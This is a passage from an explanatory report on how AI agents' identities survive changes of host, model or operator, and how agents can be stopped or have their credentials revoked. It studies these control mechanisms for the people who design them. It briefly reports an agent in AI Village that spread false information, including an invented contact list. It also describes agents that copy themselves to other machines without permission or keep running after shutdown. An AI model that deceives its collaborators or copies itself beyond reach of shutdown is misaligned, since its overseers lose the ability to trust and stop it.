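Anyone can download a public repository without logging in, so Firm A could have a program back it up every night. If there is no backup and no relay has a copy, the agent keeps its DID at H2 but loses its old posts. Firm A can add missing media files later if their hashes match.

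A missing rotation key is much more serious. If H1 disappears along with the only rotation key, nobody can sign an operation that names a new host, and the agent is about as stuck as a bot whose Mastodon server has vanished. The AT Protocol guide suggests that users without their own key may still recover through the old host's operator, or by working with the directory during the 72-hour window. But the did:plc specification gives the directory no way to change an identity without a rotation key, so firm A should not count on the directory's help.

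If firm A has its own key and backups, it could also move the agent after H1 suspended it for fraud, because the mechanism works whether or not a ban is fair.

### Who holds the keys in practice

By default, the host holds an account's only rotation keys. The PLC Organization (2026), a new association that plans to run the directory, defends this arrangement because people find it hard to look after cryptographic keys. If the host has the keys, a user who forgets a password can regain control of the account by email.

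Rob (2025), in *Rotation Key Census, December 2025*, measured how many users also had keys of their own. Rob recorded which accounts had been active since 19 November 2025 and looked up each one's log in the directory. After excluding about 21,600 special cases, mostly accounts copied from other networks, Rob found the following:

| Type of account | Active accounts | Accounts with independent control |
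|---|---|---|
| On Bluesky's hosts | 4,093,781 | 157 |
| On other hosts with several users | 10,986 | 262 |
| On a host with only one active user | 997 | 997 (assumed) |
| Using did:web | 73 | 73 (assumed) |

About one in 26,000 accounts on Bluesky's hosts had its own rotation key, compared with about one in 42 on other shared hosts. Rob attributes the difference partly to users on the other hosts knowing more about the protocol, and partly to migration tools that offer a key during the move. Blacksky, an independent host, has such a tool. These figures probably overstate how many users could leave without help, because some will have lost the private key or have no recent backup.

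Rob also found that Bluesky uses the same two rotation keys for every account it hosts. A user who has no other key can leave only if Bluesky signs the move, and some kinds of account takedown prevent it from signing. Under the directory's rules, Bluesky could sign a move with its lower-ranked key and then cancel it with the higher-ranked one within 72 hours. A user could prevent this by signing the move with a personal key that ranks above both.

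There are many independent hosts, but they are small. In January 2026, the Bluesky Directory newsletter counted 2,833 active hosts, 86 of them run by Bluesky. More recent figures suggest that few accounts have moved to the others. PDS MOOver's *Find a PDS*, a directory for people who want to change hosts, lists 42,197 accounts at Blacksky, 29,508 at Eurosky and 8,452 at tngl.sh. The total, about 80,000, is less than 0.2% of the 47.9 million accounts that bskycheck's *Bluesky User Count (Live) & Stats* reported on 26 November 2026. It includes people who first signed up at these three hosts, so it is an upper limit on the number of accounts that moved to them.

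None of these figures counts AI agents separately from human users. A firm that runs an agent for business is better placed than most people to store a key and make backups. But if it accepts the default settings, its agent can move only with the host's consent, as is true of a Mastodon account's followers.

### The PLC directory

Every did:plc account depends on the same directory, whichever host it uses. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) counted 66.9 million identities in the directory, well above the number of accounts. The difference is probably due in part to the directory keeping the logs of identities that people no longer use.

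The directory cannot forge a change to an identity, since it does not have the rotation keys. Its specification admits two kinds of attack that it could still carry out:

- **Denial of service.** The directory could reject a valid operation or withhold information about an identity. If it refused operation 3 in the purchasing agent's log, the agent's DID would keep leading to H1.
- **Misordering.** When a log forks, the directory could present the wrong branch. After firm A cancelled the attacker's operation in the earlier example, the directory could still send suppliers to the attacker's server.

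The two attacks differ in how easily outsiders can detect and repair them. Anyone can download every operation in the directory, including cancelled ones, and apply the recovery rules independently. Several parties can keep their own copies, such as the read-only one at plc.wafflehouse.dev. These copies could expose a wrong branch and keep answering lookups if the main directory went offline. But they cannot accept new operations, so they would not help firm A if the directory refused its update. A refusal during an attack could do permanent harm, because firm A has only 72 hours to submit its replacement.

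The directory's operator also limits how many updates it accepts. In *PLC Directory and Rate-Limits* (2026), Newbold announced more generous limits for hosts that update many existing identities at once. Many hosts were about to add a new type of key to their users' identities, for a feature called spaces. Hosts can make these changes in bulk because they hold their users' rotation keys.

Bluesky developed did:plc and has run its directory from the start. In September 2025, it announced a plan to transfer the directory to an independent Swiss association (*Creating an Independent Public Ledger of Credentials (PLC) Directory Organization*, 2025). The association would set policies and rate limits, own any related intellectual property and coordinate further development. Bluesky described this as an intermediate step and did not expect a single global directory to be the final design.

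A year later, on 28 September 2026, the PLC Organization announced that it formally existed. It had adopted its statute and opened a bank account. It described taking over the directory as its next major step, and it still had to write the policies that would apply after the transfer. Newbold's 24 November notice about rate limits does not mention a handover.

The association has no owners, and its members cannot receive its assets if it dissolves. It is not yet financially independent of Bluesky, which paid for its initial work. Its five board members include Newbold, who works for Bluesky, and Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who disclosed a very small investment in the company. The others are Richard Barnes, who helped found the certificate authority Let's Encrypt; Thyla van der Merwe, a cryptography lead at Google; and Wendy Seltzer, a lawyer with long experience of internet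 standards.

The transfer would end Bluesky's control over which updates the directory accepts. Bluesky would still hold the rotation keys for most of the accounts it hosts, so it could refuse to sign a move for any of them.

*From Conversations to Commitments* mentions that a single organisation or a consortium could also run a separate directory. A group of buyers and suppliers could then set its own rules for admitting agents, but services that use only the public directory could not look those agents up.

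### Standardisation at the IETF

Developers argued for standardising the protocol at an IETF meeting in Montreal in November 2025, and the IETF approved a working group charter on 19 March 2026. AT Protocol's *Kicking off the ATP Working Group at the IETF* (2026) presents standardisation as a way to give the core protocol a home outside Bluesky.

Under the IETF charter, moving an account must not break references to it, and account identifiers should survive a change of host. The working group promises continued support for did:plc and did:web, but does not plan to standardise did:plc itself. It will set requirements for identifier systems and create a public list of recommended ones, which could later include alternatives to did:plc.

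By the group's July 2026 meeting, developers had written drafts on repositories and on how servers synchronise them. Both described the system as it already worked, and the IETF listed them as related drafts that the group had not yet adopted. The format of record addresses was causing difficulty because the addresses include DIDs, whose colons conflict with the general rules for web-style addresses. Newbold's *Current Doc Status* listed the document on account identifiers as "Not started". That document will have to deal with the PLC directory's central role, since the charter also states that the network "will not depend on the existence of any single privileged entity".

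## How AI agents are identified today, and which identities can move

Many AI agents have no identity of their own to move. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures from other reports showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run agents on shared API keys (secret strings that give programs access to a service), and the rest let agents use credentials meant for people. These figures suit the paper's argument that agents need new identity infrastructure. If firm A's purchasing agent used a shared key, a supplier's records would show that an order came from firm A, but not which of firm A's programs placed it.

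Systems that do identify individual agents base the identifier on different things. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, uses a web address, and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID uses an entry in a company's directory. Other systems use cryptographic keys, which the holder can take anywhere. Rodriguez's agent:// scheme bases the identifier on the organisation that vouches for the agent.

### A2A agent cards

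A2A (short for Agent2Agent) lets one agent hand work to another, even if different companies built them. Google released it in April 2025. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains how agents find each other through agent cards, small files that operators publish at a fixed path on a domain. The purchasing agent's card might be at agents.firm-a.example/.well-known/agent-card.json. If a supplier's agent wanted to ask about an order, its software would:

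1. fetch the card from that path;
2. read the purchasing agent's name, skills and login requirements, and the list of addresses where it accepts messages;
3. pick the first address on the list that uses a connection method it supports;
4. send a message there and follow the resulting task until it finishes.

Ghumare's sample cards have no identifier apart from the address, so Rodriguez treats the card's address as the agent's identity. If firm A owns the domain, it can keep that identity when it changes cloud companies by updating the addresses listed in the card. If a vendor owns the domain, the agent is as tied to its host as a Mastodon account is. It is slightly worse off, because A2A standardises cards, tasks, messages and task results but has no equivalent of Mastodon's Move message.

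Unfinished work also depends on the server. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the server creates each task's identifier, and the other agent cannot supply one. If firm A switched servers without copying its task records, a supplier asking about an open order would get a "task not found" error.

The first stable version of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project. A supplier that had saved the agent's public key could recognise the same signer on a card at a new domain. But signing is optional, and Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a guide to checking cards for errors, accepts unsigned ones. It also warns about cards signed with a published test key, because anyone can look up the private half of that key, so the signature doesn't show who signed the card.

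A card does not reveal the agent's model, memory or internal tools. Ghumare explains that A2A is designed to treat the other agent as opaque. Firm A could therefore replace provider M's model without changing the card, and suppliers could not tell from A2A alone.

The available adoption figures come from organisations that promote the protocol. *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), published in April by the Linux Foundation, which then hosted the project, reported that more than 150 organisations supported A2A and that Google, Microsoft and AWS had built it into their platforms. Ghumare, writing on the Agentic AI Foundation's website in August, repeats the figure of 150 and adds that the specification has about 25,000 stars on GitHub, which measure developers' interest more than use. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026)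 reports the Agentic AI Foundation's own count of its members, which rose from fewer than 40 in December 2025 to more than 250. Those members support a range of projects, and A2A became one of those projects only in August. None of these figures shows how many agents have cards or use them to deal with other companies.

### Certificates and company directories

A company's internal systems need to identify which program is requesting access. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is a standard for naming running programs and verifying their identities. Firm A might name its agent spiffe://firm-a.example/purchasing-agent. When the agent starts, firm A's identity server checks properties of its process, such as the machine and container where it is running. The server then issues a short-lived certificate containing the agent's name, and the agent presents this certificate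 to firm A's other systems.

The name does not have to identify the machine. If firm A moves the program to another cloud company, firm A's identity server can issue a new certificate with the same name, provided firm A has set up the server to check the new machines. But the name begins with firm A's trust domain, the group of systems that rely on its identity server, so another company could keep the name only if it also took over that domain.

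Otsuka and colleagues evaluated ten standards, regulations and guidelines for use with agents. The only entry they rated production-ready was SPIFFE together with WIMSE, a related IETF effort. The rating applies only to identifying programs, because a SPIFFE certificate does not show what an agent may do. HashiCorp has added SPIFFE to Vault, its widely used software for managing passwords and keys.

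Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents entries in the directory that many companies already use for employees' accounts. An administrator sets up a blueprint for a type of agent and creates agent identities from it. The blueprint holds the login credentials, and the agent's program uses them to get access tokens for the agent's identity. Each identity belongs to one company's section of the directory, called a tenant. Firm A could run the agent outside Microsoft's cloud or change its model and still keep the directory entry. Firm A could not move the entry to a competing directory, and firm B would have to create a new identity in its own tenant if it took over the agent.

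*SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a directory for long-running agents. Each agent has a permanent record, and administrators can replace the agent's credentials, client software and running processes without changing that record. Past logins must remain attributed to the same agent even if someone later edits its profile. The record is authoritative only within one identity domain. Another organisation can link one of its own identities to the record, but SoulAuth does not treat the two as the same identity. Wang and colleagues found that their first public release only partly conformed to the design. One gap was in tying past events to the permanent record, which is a main purpose of the system.

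Web Bot Auth lets websites recognise visiting bots. Websites have usually relied on how a bot describes itself, which anyone can copy, or on lists of network addresses, which change when the bot moves to another cloud company. Under Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes public keys on its domain. The bot signs each web request with a matching private key and includes the domain in the request, so that the website can fetch the public key and check the signature. Websites could still recognise the purchasing agent after it changed runtime hosts, as long as the new host had the private key. But if firm A used one key for all its bots, a signature would identify firm A without showing which agent had sent the request.

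### Decentralized identifiers with credentials

A DID can outlast any one company's directory if its holder keeps the keys and the DID's registry survives. In the prototype by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, the registry is a distributed ledger, a database that several organisations run together. Each organisation gives its new agents a basic credential that identifies the holder as an agent and little else. A new agent shows this credential to an issuing agent in the same organisation and receives a more detailed one, which can describe its role, abilities or permissions.

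Outsiders can check only the richer credentials, because the organisation does not share the information needed to verify the basic ones. If the purchasing agent moved from firm A to firm B, it would keep its DID, but firm B's agents could not verify its old basic credential. It would need a richer credential from an issuer that firm B trusted, or a new one from firm B itself.

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues tested the design with two simulated organisations, whose agents used different software frameworks and communicated through A2A. They wrote the steps of the identity check into the agents' instructions in ordinary language and had the AI models carry them out. The approach proved feasible, but the test revealed limitations when a model alone controlled the security procedure. Ordinary code could run the steps in a fixed order, but a model can judge credentials written as free text,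 which would spare organisations from first agreeing on a common format.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, separate control of the identity from its everyday use. The person or organisation in charge of an agent creates two key pairs:

- **The administrative key** can change the DID document, including the agent's service address.
- **The operational key** lets the agent request credentials and sign its responses to other agents.

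Firm A could keep the administrative key in its own offices and put only the operational key on the rented machine. Someone who broke into the machine could then impersonate the agent but could not take over its DID. The AT Protocol's rotation and signing keys divide control in a similar way.

In AgentDID, credentials describe where an agent came from, what it can do and which rules it complies with. To confirm which model the agent uses, an issuer sends it a prompt and checks the answer for a watermark, a hidden pattern the model adds to its text. The issuer can also test the agent's tools and record its benchmark scores. If firm A replaced provider M's model, the DID would stay the same, but the credentials describing the model and its scores would be out of date.

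Since credentials can go out of date, AgentDID also lets one agent check another's current condition. If a supplier's agent were checking the purchasing agent, it would work like this:

1. The supplier's agent sends a random number. The purchasing agent signs it together with its credentials, which shows that it holds the operational key and is not replaying an old answer.
2. The supplier's agent sets a small task with a time limit, such as summarising a text and using a tool to compute its hash.
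3. If the two agents are continuing an earlier conversation, each computes a hash of the conversation so far. The purchasing agent signs its hash, and the supplier's agent compares the two.

Matching hashes are meant to show that the purchasing agent has kept track of the conversation. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because a program could save the transcript and hash it without passing it to the model.

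Xu and colleagues ran AgentDID on an Ethereum test network. Registering a DID took about 15 seconds, and they estimated that it would cost $0.88 on the main network. A full check took about 13.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain and the model provider. That would be acceptable before a large order but slow if a purchasing agent had to repeat it for every quote. Checks took about the same time as the number of agent pairs running them at once rose from 1 to 50, but this is a small test for a system meant to handle millions of agents. Xu and colleagues report no results for the watermark check.

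Even a key that works everywhere does not tell a supplier whether to trust the agent. Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, an early draft written for the IETF, calculate the main part of an agent's identifier from its public key P:

base32(RIPEMD-160(SHA-256(P)))

RIPEMD-160 is another hash function, with a 160-bit output. As with did:plc, anyone can check an identifier by repeating the calculation. Duda and colleagues nevertheless expect people to trust an agent because of the provider that manages it, recognisable by its domain name. They do not expect agents to maintain long-term reputations of their own. If they are right, an agent would gain little by taking its identifier to another provider, because most of the trust would stay with the old one.

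### Blockchain registrations

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Each registration is a non-fungible token, a unique blockchain entry with a recorded owner. The agent's full identifier consists of the blockchain, the registry's address on it and the token's number. The token links to a registration file, which can list the agent's A2A card, DIDs and other contact details. If firm A moved the purchasing agent, it would update the file and keep the same token.

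A second registry holds feedback about agents, filed under their token numbers, so the feedback would remain available if the agent changed hosts or firm A transferred the token to a new owner. The registration cannot move to another blockchain. If the agent also registered on another one, it would have a second identifier, and people would need the registration file to connect the two.

### An AT Protocol host built for agents

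AT Protocol hosts usually expect a person with an email address to sign up. solpbc's *rookery* is open-source host software for AI agents instead, and solpbc, a public benefit corporation, runs a live server with it that is part of the Bluesky network. Agents join through a sign-up method that, according to solpbc's *the welcome mat*, needs no human involvement. solpbc's *Agent Guide* gives these steps:

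1. The agent generates an RSA key pair. RSA is a long-established type of public-key cryptography.
2. It downloads the host's terms of service and signs them.
3. It sends the host the signature, the handle it wants and proof that it holds the private key.
4. The host creates a did:plc identity and an empty repository, and sends back the identifier and handle.

From then on, the agent uses its RSA key to authorise each new record. The signed terms show that someone with the key accepted them, but sign-up does not require the operator's name.

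solpbc describes rookery as giving agents "their own identity", but the RSA key controls only the agent's account at this host. Control of a did:plc identity depends on PLC Directory's rotation keys, which have to be of certain elliptic-curve types, so the RSA key cannot serve as one. The agent has no opportunity to submit a rotation key when it signs up, and the host does not send one back. Unless the host provides one later, the agent cannot move its identity without the host's help.

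The host may not be able to help either. The functions solpbc lists for rookery include downloading a repository, but not signing a change of host or importing an account from another host. An agent could copy its public records to another host, but it would probably have to publish them under a new DID. solpbc could fix this without changing the AT Protocol by letting agents register a rotation key at sign-up and adding the missing functions. For now, an agent on rookery depends on its host almost as much as a Mastodon bot does, even though its identifier is designed to be portable.

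### The agent:// scheme

Under Rodriguez's agent:// scheme, the invoice-approval agent at Acme has this name:

agent://acme.com/workflow/approval/invoice/agent_01h455vb4pex5vsknk084sn02q

| Part | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trust root | acme.com | The organisation that vouches for the agent |
| Capability path | workflow/approval/invoice | What the agent does, from general to specific |
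| Agent ID | agent_01h455vb4pex5vsknk084sn02q | A type label and a unique code that includes the time of creation |

Changing any of these parts creates a new identity. Optional settings can follow the agent ID but are not part of the name.

The agent publishes its current network address in a distributed hash table (DHT), a database spread over many computers. Software locates a record in the DHT by hashing the trust root together with the capability path. Acme's agent stores its record under "workflow", "workflow/approval" and the full path, so a partner company can find Acme's approval agents without knowing their names. The record also contains a token signed by Acme, valid for 30 days in Rodriguez's example. The partner gets Acme's public key from acme.com and checks that the token belongs to this agent, has not expired and covers the requested task.

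When Acme changes cloud providers, the agent updates the address in its record and keeps its name. If another company, Globex, starts vouching for the agent, Globex has to give it a new name and token. Rodriguez intends this, arguing that a change of organisational authority should require fresh approval. Partners' links therefore still work when the agent has only changed machines, but partners get a warning when a different organisation becomes responsible for it.

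The organisation that vouches for an agent does not have to run it. Acme could hire a contractor to operate the invoice agent without renaming it. But if Acme adopted a new domain after a merger, it would have to rename all its agents, even if the same staff still ran them.

A change in the agent's job also requires a new name. If Acme reclassified the invoice agent as an expense-approval agent, the agent would need a new ID and token, and an auditor could not tell from the names alone that the two were connected. Rodriguez accepts this drawback so that each name always refers to the same capability.

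Rodriguez tested some of the scheme's properties, while others follow from the design:

| Property | Evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Paths can describe real capabilities | All 369 tools from five agent frameworks got a path, with no duplicates | Measured |
| Searches find the right agents | 1,000 searches among 10,000 invented registrations returned exactly the right results | Simulated |
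| Software can process names quickly | Reading a name or calculating its DHT key took under 7 microseconds | Measured |
| Names survive a change of network address | The name does not contain the address | True by construction |
| Searches stay efficient in a large network | The expected number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of computers | Assumed from the DHT's design |

Flat names, which have no hierarchy, also avoided duplicates, because the real tools already had distinctive names. This weakens the result for capability paths. Rodriguez also tested 196 invented entries, some of them deliberately similar, and the hierarchical paths produced 23 groups of duplicates, compared with 20 for the flat names. The real examples were all tools, which usually do one thing each. An agent that requests quotes, compares them and places orders would be harder to fit under a single path.

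Rodriguez acknowledges that the perfect search results were expected, because the test calculated the correct answers from the same invented registrations. The simulation ran in one program on one computer, so it did not test a move between real hosts or measure how long partners might keep receiving an agent's old address.

### What survives each kind of move

The table below shows whether an agent's identifier survives a change of account host, runtime host, model provider or operator. Some systems have no account host in the usual sense, so for them that column covers whatever stores the identity's public entry, such as the web server that publishes an A2A card. The table assumes that the old operator hands over any keys the agent needs.

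| System | New account host | New runtime host | New model provider | New operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | Yes, if the domain stays the same | Yes, with an updated card | Yes | Only if the new operator gets the domain |
| SPIFFE | No public entry | Yes, within the same trust domain | Yes | Only if the new operator gets the trust domain |
| Entra Agent ID | No | Yes, perhaps with new login credentials | Yes | No, if the new operator has its own tenant |
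| Web Bot Auth | Yes, if the domain stays the same | Yes | Yes | Only if the new operator gets the domain |
| DIDs in Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues' prototype | No, the DID stays on its ledger | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it needs new credentials |
| AgentDID | No, the DID stays on its blockchain | Yes | Yes, but some credentials go out of date | Yes, but some credentials go out of date |
| ERC-8004 | The file can move; the token stays on its blockchain | Yes | Yes | Yes, by transferring the token |
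| AT Protocol account | Yes, with the old host's help or a personal rotation key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AT Protocol account on rookery | Not with the functions listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| agent:// | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the capability path stays the same | Only if the same organisation still vouches for it |

Every identifier in the table can stay the same when an agent changes model provider, even though a new model may alter the agent's behaviour more than any other change. A supplier could learn of the change from AgentDID's credentials, but only if it checked them and the issuer kept them up to date. Ramil and colleagues propose tying the identity to the model itself, which would expose the change more directly. But firm A could not easily do this with a rented model, because it would have to rely on provider M to report the model's hash honestly.

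All of these systems also let an agent move to another machine, so an operator does not need a DID just to switch cloud companies. They differ most when the agent gets a new operator. Key-based identifiers can pass to the new operator along with the keys, while the others usually stay with the old organisation or its domain. Of these systems, A2A and SPIFFE have the strongest evidence of business use, and both keep an agent's identity under the domain of the organisation that runs or hosts it.

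## Stopping an agent and withdrawing its credentials

Suppose the purchasing agent develops a fault one night and starts ordering everything twice. Firm A, the cloud company, provider M, the host H1 and the suppliers can each do something about it, but they control different parts of the agent. Between them they have six switches:

| Switch | Who can use it | What it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
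| Stop the program | Firm A or the cloud company | The program's own decisions and actions | Work it has already passed to other systems |
| Cut off the model | Provider M or firm A | Outputs from that model | Ordinary code and scheduled jobs; the whole agent, if firm A switches models |
| Take down the account | H1; firm A can also deactivate or delete it | Public posts through H1 | The program, including orders it places elsewhere |
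| Block the identifier | Each supplier, app or relay, for itself | Dealings with the agent at that service | The program, and its dealings with everyone else |
| Deactivate the identifier | Anyone with one of its rotation keys | Use of the DID wherever people look it up | The program, which could get a new DID |
| Revoke a credential | Whoever issued it | New actions that need the credential, if suppliers check it | The program, the account and other credentials |

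Only someone who controls the rented machine can stop the program itself. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's identifier to the process number that an operating system gives each running program, which makes it possible to restrict one program without affecting the others. An agent's identifier can likewise help people identify the right agent, but an operating system can also end any program it numbers, because it runs them all. Neither the PLC directory nor any other identity system described so far has a connection to firm A's machine.

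### Stopping the program

Ending the program may not end its work, because agents pass tasks to other systems. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, examine the signs that people might take as proof of a shutdown:

| What firm A sees | What it proves | What may still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Another system confirms a cancellation | That system accepted or attempted the cancellation | The underlying work, its sub-tasks and any actions already prepared |
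| The process exits | One process has ended | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and queued messages |
| The issuer revokes a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Work already accepted, and other tokens derived from it |

For example, the purchasing agent might reserve stock with a supplier and leave a message in a queue telling another program to turn the reservation into an order. Firm A then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. But the message is still in the queue, so the other program places the order the next morning.

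Zhu and Wang propose combining a "cut" with a "fence". A cut is a lasting record that the agent's authority has ended, after which nobody can issue new permissions under it. A fence makes each system that carries out actions, such as a supplier's ordering system, refuse anything that relies on the old authority. In their tests, an action the agent had already scheduled went through in two runs with only a cancellation and in one run with only a cut. It failed in both runs that combined a cut with a fence. The tests show that fences can work, but they involved no real outside companies, so they don't show whether suppliers would install them.

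If a supplier has no fence and offers no way to ask about unfinished work, the method reports the shutdown as "indeterminate". Firm A would probably get that result often, since it cannot inspect its suppliers' systems.

Sub-agents cause a similar problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, describes a supervising agent that someone shuts down while the agents it started keep running unseen. The report recommends that the supervisor pass the shutdown signal to its sub-agents, and that sub-agents have a time limit in case the signal never arrives. But a sub-agent may also be working for someone else. If firms A and B share a price-comparison agent, Zhu and Wang's method would end its work for firm A without affecting its work for firm B.

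Agents that copied themselves to other machines without permission would be harder still to stop, since no single party could shut down every copy.

### Cutting off the model

Provider M probably knows the purchasing agent only by firm A's API key and never sees the agent's DID. A supplier with a complaint would first have to find out that the agent uses M, which neither an A2A card nor an AT Protocol account has to reveal. If firm A uses the same key for several programs, cancelling the key stops them all.

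Firm A could also get around the cut-off by switching to another model, as Void's operator can by changing a setting. If firm A runs a downloaded model on its own machines, no provider can cut it off. The cut-off is therefore more useful against a faulty agent than against a determined operator.

The program may also keep acting after it loses access to the model. If firm A's code repeats the last step when a model call fails, the agent could keep placing the same order. Firm A can prevent this by writing the program to halt when a call fails.

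### Suspending the account

In the AT Protocol, every relay, app and host keeps its own record of whether an account is active. If it is not, the service should stop redistributing the account's posts and media. AT Protocol's *Accounts* lists six more specific statuses:

| Status | Who sets it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivated | The user | A temporary pause; services hide the content but need not delete it |
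| Deleted | The user or the host | Services should remove the content |
| Suspended | The host or another service | A temporary pause |
| Taken down | The host or another service | A long-term or permanent removal |
| Throttled | The host or another service | The account has exceeded a limit, and the service has paused its new content |
| Desynchronized | The host or another service | The service may be missing some of the content |

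An account can remain active while it is throttled or desynchronized. Even deletions and takedowns are reversible, and users can reactivate a deleted account on a different host.

If H1 suspends the purchasing agent, it notifies the relays that subscribe to it, which adopt the new status and notify the apps that subscribe to them. A relay can also take an account down on its own authority, and the apps it supplies will normally do the same. An app that uses two relays with different policies may receive conflicting statuses for the same agent and then has to decide which to accept.

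Unlike the agent's posts, status messages carry no proof that an app receiving them through a relay can check. If a relay reports that H1 has suspended the agent, the app must either trust the relay or ask H1. AT Protocol's guidance is to ask the current host when in doubt, but a host can misreport whether an account is active. Services also need to limit how many status changes they process, because an attacker could overwhelm them. Such a limit might leave a misbehaving account stuck as active, so the suggested response is to suspend the accounts involved.

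Switching off H1's server is a poor substitute for a takedown. When a host goes offline, other services by default leave its accounts' status unchanged, at least for a time, so that a brief fault does not make them all disappear. The agent could not publish anything new through H1, but apps could keep showing its old requests as those of an active account, and suppliers might still respond to them.

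A takedown at H1 also loses most of its effect if the agent moves. Other services treat the account as belonging to H2 once its DID document names H2, H2 reports it as active, and H2 has a correctly signed copy of its repository. The move doesn't require H1's consent if firm A has its own rotation key. Few users have one, but an operator who expects to be banned has a good reason to register one in advance.

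### Blocking the identifier

If a supplier refuses all dealings with the agent's DID, that block still applies when the agent moves between H1 and H2, or to any other host. Firm A could create a new DID to avoid the block, but the agent would lose its followers, its history and any credentials issued to the old one.

According to *Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation*, a post on an ActivityPub developers' forum, Bluesky cannot take down an account on a host it does not own. Its moderation service blocks the account or post by attaching a "takedown" label. Bluesky also has regional moderation services, whose labels hide content only from people who subscribe to those services.

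*User ban controversy reveals Bluesky’s decentralized aspiration isn’t reality* (Sheffield, 2025), an article for the news site Flux, describes how such a block extended to Blacksky, the independent host, in October 2025. Bluesky's moderators banned a user called Link, whose account was at Blacksky and in good standing there. Link could still read other people's posts and change settings at Blacksky, but nobody there could see Link's own posts. The block lasted almost a full day, and Link said it came without explanation.

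Blacksky relied on Bluesky's AppView, the service that gathers posts from many hosts and prepares them for display, and the AppView was leaving out Link's posts. Blacksky itself had not removed anything. Other users found the posts in the network's public stream of new records, which programs can read directly. If Bluesky blocked the purchasing agent in this way, a supplier who used the Bluesky app would no longer see its requests, but one whose software read the public stream would still receive them.

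The case concerns one human user, but the same software handles AI agents' accounts. It also shows that a host may be unable to keep an account's posts visible. Blacksky was willing to keep serving the account but had no other AppView to show its posts. As more independent AppViews appear, a ban by any one will have less effect, and outsiders who want to isolate an agent will have to persuade several services to block it.

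A banned operator may not know about the ban. Bluesky used to send its moderation notices by email and had no way to contact users on independent hosts, according to *Introducing the moderation inbox* (Rodericks, 2026). In October 2026 it announced an inbox inside the Bluesky app, where those users can now see decisions and appeal against them. But an agent's program can post without opening the app, so firm A would have to remember to check the inbox.

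Individual suppliers can also block the agent from their own accounts. According to AT Protocol's *Why are blocks on Bluesky public?*, a block prevents replies, direct messages and notifications between the two accounts, but people can still read public posts by logging out. The purchasing agent could likewise log out and keep collecting a supplier's published prices.

A service that does not know which agents are causing trouble may be able to block them all. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, which a service could close in an emergency while people continued to use the ordinary website. For example, a supplier hit by a wave of duplicate orders could shut its agent channel without first identifying the purchasing agent. This would also block well-behaved agents, and it would not stop agents that could use the human website.

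Each of these blocks applies only to the service that imposes it. AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a chat room and files, banned an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model after it had spread false information for months. It once invented a list of 93 contacts, and four agents spent four days looking for the list. Reid and colleagues call the ban a genuine remedy but point out that it covered only the Village's platform.

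### Deactivating the identifier

A "tombstone" operation ends a did:plc identity by clearing its keys, handle and host address. PLC Directory accepts a tombstone signed with any of the identity's current rotation keys. Other services should then treat the agent's account as deleted. Suppliers that look up the agent's DID will no longer find a key to verify its new signatures, so its credentials become hard to use. Suppliers with a saved copy of the DID document may not notice until they refresh it.

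The 72-hour recovery window applies to tombstones too, and only a higher-ranked key can reverse one. The outcome therefore depends on who holds the keys:

| Rotation keys, highest first | Who signs the tombstone | Who can reverse it within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| H1's only | H1 | Nobody, if H1 has just one key |
| Firm A's, then H1's | H1 | Firm A |
| Firm A's, then H1's | Firm A | Nobody |

Suppose H1 signs a tombstone at 09:00 on Monday because it believes firm A is committing fraud. If firm A's key ranks higher, firm A has until 09:00 on Thursday to restore the identity, and can remove H1's key when it does. H1 can therefore end the identity permanently only if firm A doesn't restore it within those three days. If firm A signs the tombstone with its own top-ranked key, the tombstone is final immediately, even if it was a mistake.

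Tombstones are thus a good way for an operator to retire an agent. Outsiders such as a supplier, a court or the PLC directory cannot use them to remove a dishonest operator's agent unless someone with a rotation key cooperates. Even then, firm A could create a new DID and connect the same program to it.

Experts disagree about how much of an agent's identity to erase when it retires. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South et al., 2025) recommends that organisations permanently remove a compromised agent's identity, because revoking its access alone could leave registrations that an attacker might exploit. A company's central directory would delete the agent, then tell every connected system to remove the agent from its access lists. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping four states (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that nobody confuses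 withdrawing an agent's access with deleting its record.

Keeping the record seems better for agents that deal with outsiders, provided that the organisation removes every permission. A supplier may have to investigate an order months after the organisation has retired the agent that placed it. A did:plc tombstone works here because it ends the use of the identity but leaves the log of its keys and hosts public.

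### Revoking credentials

Firm A could revoke the purchasing agent's credential for placing orders and still let the agent ask for quotes. Only the issuer can revoke a credential, though a supplier can always refuse to accept it. If an industry body had certified the agent's security, neither firm A nor H1 could revoke that certificate.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists reasons other than theft for revoking an agent's credentials: the end of a task, a change of model or instructions, tampering with the agent's memory and unusual patterns of activity. Chan and colleagues note that claims about an agent's behaviour can become outdated the longer it runs, but they leave open when an issuer should revoke a certificate containing such claims.

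*Provable Authority* (2026) points out that an unexpired credential with a valid signature may still have been revoked. The supplier needs information newer than the credential to find out, and can get it in three ways.

**Status lists.** The W3C's Bitstring Status List, a standard from 2025, works like this:

1. Firm A gives each credential a position on a list, such as number 4,213, and includes the position and the list's web address in the credential.
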